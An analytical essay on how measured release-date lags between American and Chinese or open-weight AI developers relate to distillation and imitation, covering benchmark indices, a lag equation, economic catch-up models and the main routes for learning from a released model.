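# Distillation, imitation and the reading of short lags between AI developers

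## What a measured lag compares

Companies that build large AI models release new ones every few weeks or months, and outside researchers score each release on a range of tests. The scores and release dates show how long after one company a rival reached the same level. Most such comparisons set American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) against Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai). The American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can send requests and receive answers but can't download the model. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Recent estimates mostly put the Chinese or open-weight models two to nine months behind.

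A measured lag is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how the follower caught up. Suppose a leader, the developer that first reaches a given level of capability, releases a model in March, and a follower releases one with the same score in August. The follower may have done its own research throughout and would have finished in August whatever the leader did. Or it may have collected answers from the leader's model and trained its own model on them. The lag is five months in both cases, but a follower that relied on the leader's answers would have been much further behind if the leader had kept its model private.

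### Three frontiers on one timeline

A fuller set of dates for the same invented story shows how much the five months leave out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The leader finishes a model that scores 150 and starts using it inside the company. |
| 1 March | The leader sells access to the model. |
| 1 April | The follower, in a country the leader does not serve, finds resellers through whom it can collect the model's answers in bulk. |
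| 15 July | The follower finishes its own model, which also scores 150. |
| 1 August | The follower releases it. |

The *internal frontier* is the most capable model any developer has, released or not. In the table it reaches 150 on 1 January. The *public frontier* is the most capable model generally available to customers, and it reaches 150 on 1 March. The *accessible frontier* is the most capable model whose outputs a given follower can collect in practice. It differs between followers and may trail the public frontier; in the table it does so by a month.

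A developer's *holding period* is the time between when it first has a capability internally and when it releases a model with that capability. This leader's holding period is two months, and this follower's is about two weeks. The *measured lag* is the time between the leader's release at a given capability level and the follower's release at that level. Here it is five months, from 1 March to 1 August, but the follower had the capability internally about six and a half months after the leader did.

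Outsiders rarely learn when a developer first had a model internally. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that staff had the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it on 7 April as part of its Project Glasswing. The holding period was therefore six weeks if the February version was the one launched, which scaling01 doubts outsiders can confirm. Someone who does not count the Glasswing launch as general availability might instead use 9 June, when Claude Fable 5, a model with nearly the same estimated capability, came out. That would make the holding period fifteen weeks. So even when the internal date is known, the holding period depends on what counts as a release.

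### Reading a lag off the scores

Several estimates below rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes this single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. According to scaling01's explanation of the method, Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A statistical fit then assigns each model the capability that best predicts all its results. Models tested on different benchmarks can therefore be compared on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

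The usual way to turn scores into months is to measure the *backward-looking gap*, which is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) defines this gap as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on the general index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap was 3.4 months, because GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already out with a score of 60, but its nine-point lead over GLM-5.2 does not enter the calculation.

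Because releases come in steps, a tiny change in score can make the backward-looking gap jump. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 on 17 December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 on 31 March 2025. Suppose a follower releases a model on 1 June 2025.

- If the model scores 142, o1 was the first to reach that level, and the lag is five and a half months.
- If it scores 143, o1 falls just short. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first, and the lag is two months.

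A one-point difference has cut the measured lag by three and a half months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents less than four weeks of progress. The rest of the drop occurs because the frontier stayed at o1's level all winter. Longer pauses produce larger jumps in the measured lag. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, while o1's lead, the second longest, lasted a little over three months.

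A measured lag also depends on how ties are treated. A follower that exactly equals o1 is five and a half months behind if the lag is counted from the first day the frontier had that score, but two months behind if it is counted from the last day before the frontier surpassed it. Epoch counts from the last day, and in its comparison of China and the United States it also treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which would put even the imaginary model at 142 two months behind. These choices are legitimate, but two published lags are directly comparable only if they treat ties the same way.

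Analysts reduce the jumps in a few ways. Epoch computes the gap for every day and averages the results. scaling01 reports a range, measured from the nearest frontier models scoring below and above the follower. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, he calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. He also fitted straight lines through the American and the Chinese frontier models and measured a horizontal distance of 6.1 months between them. Fitted lines are steadier, but they hide a real break in trend if one has just happened.

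A measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models on a fixed index from Artificial Analysis. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days.

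All of these are statements about the past. The *forward-looking gap* is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and the pace of research, and it can differ widely from a backward-looking lag. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and extended the Chinese trend line, which reached that score on 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch (with a 90% band of roughly nine to fourteen) and a little under eight months after Kimi K3's announcement. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reached it sooner, about eight and a half to nine months after the launch. So the same analyst, using the same index, put Chinese models about five months behind looking backwards and nine to eleven looking forwards. He counted from the launch date because nobody knows the internal dates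 of the other models. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got the model, would make every forward figure six weeks longer.

A measured lag covers only capabilities the follower has already reached. It contains no information about when the follower will reach later ones, though it is easily read as a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago, then tells readers to expect today's most powerful American capabilities from China in about six months. That forecast assumes that the follower will make the next advances as fast as the leader did, which may be true but can't be inferred from the lag.

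### The main estimates

The most cited figure is Epoch AI's for China. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months. The fourteen-month lag was the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. When the data ended, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

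Epoch AI also compared open-weight with closed models, whatever their country. It estimated that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) behind. For the four-month figure, Epoch used a lenient rule. It recomputed the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must have the strictly higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months, since it equals nearly seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

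The seven-month lag for China and the later four-month lag for open-weight models come from separate comparisons, so the difference between them does not show a narrowing. Epoch AI's earlier open-weight estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, which means that estimate has risen slightly. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and for 2026 the two comparisons involve largely the same models. In earlier years, the open-weight group also included American models such as Meta's Llama series, which is probably one reason it was closer to the frontier than China was.

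The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the lag directly for one dangerous skill by running open and closed models through its own hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never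 been at the cyber frontier, so the four-to-seven-month range describes the best open model and understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and that the figure should not be applied to other capabilities. (Its broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.) AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive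 cyber tasks.

Newer estimates, up to December 2026, still vary. Raschka's tracker mostly shows lags of two to six months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that estimate for GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the overall lag may be nine months.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index by scaling01's bracket, 95 days behind on Raschka's tracker, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index, putting 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers and giving more weight to agentic work. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. That comparison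 counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Epoch AI had already noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Public tests are therefore more likely to understate a lag than to overstate it.

All these estimates use release dates. Epoch dates models by their release, AISI counts the months between releases, and Raschka looks for the first publicly available closed model with an equal score. They therefore compare a follower's release with the public frontier and leave out the internal frontier. Epoch acknowledges that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may understate the gap. The omission would cancel out if leader and follower held their models equally long. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens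 to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its author's personal estimate is that this adds about two months to the American lead.

### Distillation and imitation

A measured lag also doesn't show how the follower caught up. The most discussed shortcut is *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the simplest version, a follower sends a released model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Imitation is broader than distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another, and includes efficiency methods the leader has already proved, training material that vendors sell far more cheaply a few months later, published research ideas, and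 theft. A follower can benefit from theft or gossip before a model is released, but distillation through a public service can't start until the follower can query the model, which is the day its accessible frontier moves.

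## When a follower's progress depends on the leader's release date

A follower can't distill the leader's model until it is released, so a later release can delay the follower too. The measured lag can then stay the same while the follower falls much further behind in what it can build.

### The lag equation

The *development lag* is the time between the leader's and the follower's reaching the same capability internally. To get it from the measured lag, add the time the leader held its model back and subtract the time the follower did:

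development lag = measured lag + leader's holding period − follower's holding period

In symbols, D = M + H − h. For the invented leader that finished on 1 January, this gives 5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.5 months.

The equation is true by definition for every leader and follower, however the follower caught up, so it can't show what would happen if the leader behaved differently. If the leader holds its next model for one month longer, H rises by one and either D or M has to change. A follower that does all its own research finishes when it would have anyway, so D stays the same and the measured lag shrinks by a month. A follower that needs the leader's outputs finishes a month later, so D grows by a month and the measured lag stays the same.

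### Two routes to the same capability

The simplest way to model this is to give the follower two routes and let it finish by whichever is quicker. On the independent route it reaches the capability N months after the leader did, where N is the *independent lag*: the development lag there would be if the follower learned nothing from the leader's released models. On the copying route it waits H months for the release and then needs C more months, where C is the *copying time*. So

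D = the smaller of N and H + C

If the follower releases its model as soon as it is ready, the measured lag is D − H, which gives

M = the smaller of N − H and C

Take a leader that finishes in month 0, a follower that would finish alone in month 10, and a copying time of three months.

| Leader releases in | Copying route ends in | Independent route ends in | Measured lag | Development lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
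| Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 10 | 3 months | 4 months |
| Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 10 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Month 8 | Month 11 | Month 10 | 2 months | 10 months |
| Never | – | Month 10 | None | 10 months |

The two routes take equally long when H + C = N. Here that means a release in month 7, since three months of copying would then also end in month 10. If the leader releases before month 7, the follower is *tied*: each month the leader delays also delays the follower by a month. If the leader releases after month 7, the follower still finishes in month 10, and further delay only brings the leader's release closer to the follower's. A leader that waited until month 12 would release two months after the follower.

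A follower can get ahead of the leader only by developing its models independently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a similar point about companies with little computing power. They can invent better methods, reproduce other companies' methods, or train on rivals' outputs, but only inventing better methods gives them a chance of overtaking.

The three months in the example are invented but plausible. Epoch AI points out that a company which knew at once how to reproduce a rival's advance would still need a training run of perhaps three months. The copying time also includes any other steps between the leader's release and the follower's finished model, such as getting access, collecting outputs and recovering from failed attempts. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the newsletter writer aiproem describes the lag of Chinese developers as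 a fairly predictable wait for access followed by a cycle of further training. On that account, a company can release its models months later than a rival even if its research ability is not months behind. The account rests partly on insiders' claims that aiproem could not verify, so it is more useful as a description of a possible mechanism than as evidence for it.

### What the measured lag hides

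The measured lag between release dates is three months whether the leader releases in month 1 or month 6, although the follower is actually four months behind in the first case and nine in the second. Before the crossover, the measured lag equals the copying time, regardless of how long the leader held its model.

An outsider can learn very little about the independent lag from the measured lag either. If the leader releases in month 1, the measured lag is three months whether the follower alone would have needed ten months or twenty, or would never have got there. An outsider can infer only that N is at least M + H, since otherwise the follower would have finished sooner by its own research. Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models is therefore compatible with an independent lag of seven months or of several years. The independent lag could also be slightly under seven months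 if the Chinese developers held their own models for longer than the Americans did.

Trends are no easier to read. Start again from a release in month 1 and a measured lag of three months, and suppose that the next comparison gives two months. Any of these changes would produce that result:

- The follower gets better at copying and now needs two months. It would still need ten months alone. The crossover moves from month 7 to month 8, so the follower is now tied over a wider range of release dates.
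- The leader holds its model until month 8. The follower has not improved at all, and the development lag has grown from four months to ten.
- The follower's own research improves so much that it would finish alone in month 3.

Better independent research shortens the measured lag only once it becomes quicker than copying. If the follower cut its independent lag from ten months to five, copying would still be quicker and the measured lag would still be three months. The measured lag can also shrink without any improvement in independent research.

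### Partial dependence

Real followers are unlikely to be wholly tied to the leader's release or wholly independent of it. The cases in between can be described by a coefficient, β, the number of months the follower's finishing date moves when the leader's release moves by one month. Under the two-date rule, β is 1 before the crossover and 0 after it, so a delay that spans the crossover has an average β between 0 and 1. For example, if the leader moves its release from month 1 to month 8, the follower's date moves from month 4 to month 10. The follower's date moves six months for the leader's seven, an average β of about 0.86.

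Intermediate values can also arise when a follower combines the two routes. In the example, if the leader releases its model in month 8, the follower is two months from finishing by itself. Under the rule, the follower gains nothing from this release, but in practice it could probably use the leader's outputs to fix its model's weak spots and finish a few weeks early.

Uncertainty has a similar effect, because even the people doing independent research don't know exactly how long it will take. Suppose the leader plans to release in month 4, so copying would end in month 7, and independent research has a 70% chance of taking longer than that. If the release slips by a week, the follower has a 70% chance of losing a week and a 30% chance of losing nothing, so β is 0.7 on average.

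For a given β, each extra month the leader delays its release adds β months to the development lag and takes 1 − β months off the measured lag. Suppose β is 0.6 and the leader moves its release from month 1 to month 6. The follower then finishes in month 7 instead of month 4, so the measured lag falls from three months to one while the development lag rises from four months to seven. Someone looking only at release dates would conclude that the follower had nearly caught up, even though it had fallen further behind in development.

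Outsiders could therefore infer β from a change in the leader's holding period, if they could see that change. For each extra month the leader held a model before release, the measured lag would fall by a month for an independent follower and hardly change for a tied one.

β does not measure how much a release helps the follower. The follower would have finished alone in month 10. A release in month 6 saves it one month and a release in month 1 saves it six, but β is 1 in both cases. So even proof that followers move in step with releases would not show that they'd be far behind on their own.

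### Older models of leaders and imitators

In *International trade and technical change* (1961), Posner tried to explain why countries with similar resources trade manufactured goods at all. He proposed that when a firm in one country invents something, other countries import it until their own firms have learned to make it.

Posner divided the imitation lag into three parts. The foreign reaction lag is the time before producers at home see the foreign invention as a threat. The domestic reaction lag is the time they then take to act, which is longer in industries with little competition. The learning period is the time they need to master the technique. He also described a demand lag, the time customers take to want the foreign product. Imports flow only between the end of the demand lag and the end of the imitation lag. If imitation takes twelve months and demand takes five to develop,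 imports last for seven months.

Copying time in AI has the same parts as in Posner's model, so it can shrink because a follower reacts faster, without any gain in technical skill. In both Posner's model and the lag equation, the visible interval is the difference between two lags. An economist who timed the imports would find seven months and could easily mistake that for the time it takes to imitate.

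Posner's starting point carries over less well to distillation. He measures the lag from when a foreign firm uses the invention successfully, and he thought it likely that alert producers would sometimes start copying before any imports arrived. This suits ideas that spread through papers or gossip, but a follower that distills needs the leader's outputs. Posner's model also has no route for a second country to develop the same product independently. That country may invent things in other industries, but it gets this product by imitation, so his imitation lag corresponds to C and nothing in the model corresponds to N.

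Later economists modelled catching up as a continuous process. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, start from an equation that Nelson and Phelps proposed in 1966:

follower's growth rate = g + c × (leader's productivity ÷ follower's productivity − 1)

Here g is the follower's growth from its own innovation, and c is the speed at which it absorbs the leader's technology. Both depend on how educated its people are. A follower that is far behind has much to absorb and grows quickly. As it gets closer, its growth slows to the leader's rate. From then on, its productivity is a constant fraction of the leader's, equal to c ÷ (c + the leader's growth rate − g). Benhabib and Spiegel describe the leader as a "locomotive" that pulls the followers along.

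If the leader's productivity grows 4% a year, the follower's own innovation gives it 2%, and c is 6%, the follower settles at three quarters of the leader's productivity and stays about seven years behind. If c doubles to 12%, the lag settles at a little under four years, although the follower still innovates at half the leader's speed. If c were zero, the lag would grow every year. A follower with much weaker research can therefore be expected to have a steady lag, provided that it keeps absorbing what the leader has done.

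In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) argue that followers copy because, over some range, copying is cheaper than inventing. The two-date rule makes the same comparison in months instead of money. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, the cost of copying tends to rise, which slows followers down, whereas the two-date rule keeps the copying time fixed. Benhabib and Spiegel give a different reason to doubt that copying time is fixed. They tested a variant of the Nelson–Phelps equation in which a follower absorbs less when it is very far behind, and it fitted the records of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better than the original. By the variant's estimates, 27 countries had too little schooling to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. The general lesson plausibly extends to AI research, although that is a long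 way from national schooling. Copying takes skill and equipment, and a follower without enough chips or engineers may not be able to use what the leader releases.

In all these growth equations, the follower learns from whatever technology the leader has, whether or not the leader has released it. This is also true of a recent equation for AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026). Each month the follower advances by its own research plus a fixed share of the capability gap between it and the leader. Gan uses this equation to ask how long a leader could stop before the follower caught up. A follower that is six months behind and does everything itself would take six months. One that relies on diffusion would take longer, because it has less left to learn as it approaches the stationary leader.

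The extra time indicates how much the follower relies on diffusion. Gan calculates that diffusion supplies about 80% of a follower's progress if the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. The share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. These percentages depend on the twelve-month estimate, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has observed a leading developer stop and measured how long the follower took to catch up.

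A release date is easy to add to Gan's equation. Suppose the follower learns only from released models, and the leader advances at a steady speed and holds each model for the same length of time before release. The follower then settles at the distance behind the *public* frontier where diffusion just makes up for its slower research. That distance doesn't depend on the holding period. In the six-month case, the measured lag is six months whether the leader releases at once or after three months, but the three-month delay increases the development lag from six months to nine.

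This version has no crossover, however long the leader holds its models, because the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's speed. Without help, the follower would fall further behind with each new level of capability, so its independent lag, N, keeps growing. The two-date rule treats N as fixed because it applies to one level at a time.

### Assumptions behind the two-date rule

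The rule assumes a single scale of capability. A follower might be tied to the leader in mathematics and independent in coding, with a different N and C for each, and one overall lag would blend them. It also matters whether the gap is measured in months or points. *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag*, an essay on information technology, uses the example of a country A whose technology doubles in capability every five years. In 1970 country B is where A was in 1950, and in 1990 it is where A was in 1980, so its lag has halved from twenty years to ten. But if A's level in 1950 was 1, A led by 16 to 1 in 1970 and by 256 to 64 in 1990, so the absolute gap grew from 15 to 192.

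It also assumes a single leader. With several, the follower can copy whichever releases first. If a second developer released an equally capable model in month 3 of the example, the follower would finish by month 6, no matter how long the original leader waited. The leaders may also learn from the follower, especially if it publishes its weights. Epoch AI expects such spillovers to run in both directions.

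A fixed copying time has to be counted from a clear date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published (if they are), and when a particular user can run it. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after hosted access began. A follower can collect a model's answers as soon as it has hosted access, but it can't build on the weights until they are available. If a follower gets access to frontier models later than the public does, its copying time grows by the length of that wait.

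Finally, the chance to copy probably affects the independent date, though the rule assumes it doesn't. Benhabib and Spiegel consider a country that can move its skilled workers between inventing and copying. In the simplest version of their model, the country puts all of them on copying while its gap to the leader is above a certain size, and all of them on inventing once the gap is below it. An AI developer that behaved like this would have hardly any independent research under way when a leader stopped releasing. The ten months in the example might be right for a follower that had worked on its own from the start, but one that had relied on copying would take longer because it would first have to build up the research it had neglected.

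## How a released model's capability reaches a follower

A follower can learn from a released model in several ways, which need different kinds of access and take different lengths of time. The two-date rule uses a single duration, C, for all of them.

| Route | What the follower needs | What mostly sets the copying time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | The teacher's weights, or its full probabilities at every step | Running both models over the training text |
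| Training on collected answers | Answers in bulk, ideally with the reasoning | Collecting and filtering, then finding a mixture that helps |
| Using the teacher as a grader or data worker | Access for as long as the work lasts | The follower's own training, which the grades feed |
| Using the model as a research assistant | An ordinary subscription | The follower's own research |
| Copying a technique | A paper, an announcement or gossip | Working out the missing details |

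### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. The finished answer contains only the chosen tokens. Distillation in its original sense trains a student model on the probabilities, which hold much more information.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean explained why the probabilities of wrong answers are useful. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot. A student model that matches these probabilities learns the correct label and also which things resemble each other.

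Very small probabilities barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them with a *temperature*, T. If a model gives option i the raw score zᵢ, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Suppose a teacher model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has only three options, with raw scores of 6 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and −3 for banana. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 3, they are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The order is the same, but the student model gets a much stronger signal that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than banana.

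The student then trains to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = α × T² × H(p, q at temperature T) + (1 − α) × H(y, q at temperature 1)

Here p is the teacher's softened probabilities, q is the student's probabilities, and y is the correct answer, if known. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The weight α sets the balance between the two errors. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with considerably less weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which reduce the first error's effect on the student by roughly that factor.

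"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In a further test, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training examples. After one adjustment to how readily it answered "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

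A follower can't normally use the technical form of distillation on a closed model. According to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), customers using an API, the service by which programs send requests to a model, can send any text they like but can't see the next-token probabilities, the architecture or the training data. The newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also concludes that this form of distillation is impossible through an API because the API doesn't expose the right information.

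Distillation proper is therefore mostly limited to developers working with their own models and anyone using an open-weight teacher. The strongest teacher a follower can use by this second route is the best open-weight model, which is months behind the frontier by most estimates.

The technique is still improving. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher's probabilities correct it as it writes. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) adds the teacher's preferences to reinforcement learning. The teacher was a version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Alibaba model, that had already gone through reinforcement learning. On mathematical reasoning tests, the combined method raised the average score of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 46.3 to 59.0, three points more than on-policy distillation did. It also beat reinforcement learning alone by about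 three points on tests that included programming. However, the experimenters could run the teacher themselves, which a follower can't do with a closed model.

### Training on collected answers

Most people now use "distillation" in a simpler sense, to mean training on the teacher's answers. The follower collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce the rest token by token. It needs many answers, but no information beyond what an ordinary customer sees.

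In 2023 many developers believed that fine-tuning an open model on ChatGPT's outputs was enough to match ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. They collected this dataset from public websites and chat channels, without querying ChatGPT themselves. About 70 paid raters compared an imitation model's answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, and judged roughly 70% of them to be as good or better.

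The raters were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Training on general conversations made the imitator's factual knowledge worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, this imitator scored 15, and ChatGPT scored 31. Another imitator, trained on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers of the same kind as the test, scored 27.

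Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that a little fine-tuning only teaches it how to present what it knows. Imitation could transfer a narrow skill, but matching ChatGPT broadly would require either a far larger and more varied set of answers or a better base model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning problems with worked solutions. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, nearly thirty times the most that Gudibande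 and colleagues used.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have done as well by itself. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples and another by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved on a single attempt.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's examples | R1 itself |
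|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On AIME, the distilled copy closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the scores of a model trained with reinforcement learning alone and R1. The copy had no reinforcement learning of its own, and DeepSeek expected that adding it would improve the score further.

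DeepSeek got this result by distilling its own model, so it had R1's complete reasoning, could generate as much of it as it wanted, and had no one trying to stop it. A follower copying a closed model would probably do worse with the same number of examples. The result also fits the 2023 finding that narrow imitation works best, since three quarters of the examples were in mathematics and programming, and all four tests are in technical subjects.

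Many developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, partly to prevent this kind of copying. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, and according to Interconnects the likely motive was fear of distillation. A follower that sees only final answers can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. But the model has to find the reasoning itself, and the follower gains nothing from problems the model never solves. The follower may also try to collect or reconstruct the hidden reasoning, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing.

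Hiding a model's reasoning protects less against imitation when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with software tools. If the tools run on the customer's computer, the customer sees every action and its result. The survey *SoK* (2026) gives an early example, AgentTuning, whose developers recorded GPT-4 doing a range of agent tasks and fine-tuned Llama models on the recordings.

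*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) describes a two-stage version of distillation. The student first trains on recordings that ended in a correct answer. Each recording is a series of triplets: a thought, a piece of code that the model runs, and the output. The student then attempts tasks itself while the teacher corrects its mistakes. Because the corrections respond to this student's own errors, the follower can't collect them in advance and needs access to the teacher during training. Losing that access halfway through would hurt more than it would if the follower were training on a dataset it had already saved.

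Collecting a teacher model's answers needn't take long. The newsletter Interconnects, whose author worked on the American open model Olmo 3, reports that the model's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and that ten times as many would be reasonable. Using the data well is often harder. The newsletter adds that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

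A mismatch between the two models can limit what the student learns. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that a strong teacher's reasoning can exceed what the student is able to learn. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that weaker students do better with reasoning in coarse steps, while stronger ones can use finer detail. It also helps if the teacher's text resembles what the student would generate itself. A follower therefore has to run experiments to find out which examples help its own model, and two followers with the same collected answers may take very different amounts of time to copy the teacher.

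### The teacher as grader and data worker

A follower can also use a released model for jobs around the training, without imitating its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* shows how many such jobs there are, because DeepSeek gave them to its own earlier models:

- DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to everyday requests. DeepSeek asked for each comparison four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, which means at least 264,000 judgements. It then trained a *reward model* on them, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.
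- V3 also checked solutions against known answers where a simple rule couldn't, and rewrote messy reasoning in readable form.
- DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generate test cases for several thousand programming problems, so that a computer could mark the student's code.

A follower could hand any of these jobs to a leader's model. Anthropic, for example, has accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers. The student receives the teacher's judgement but still has to write the answers itself. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing of this kind, in which a model uses many tokens to refine existing material into a few good ones.

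Access matters most when the teacher grades answers live during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. A teacher grading them all would have to respond reliably throughout the run. Interconnects calls such live use extremely unlikely for a developer whose access is spread over many accounts. It's easier to collect the grades beforehand and train a reward model on them, as DeepSeek did with grades from V3.

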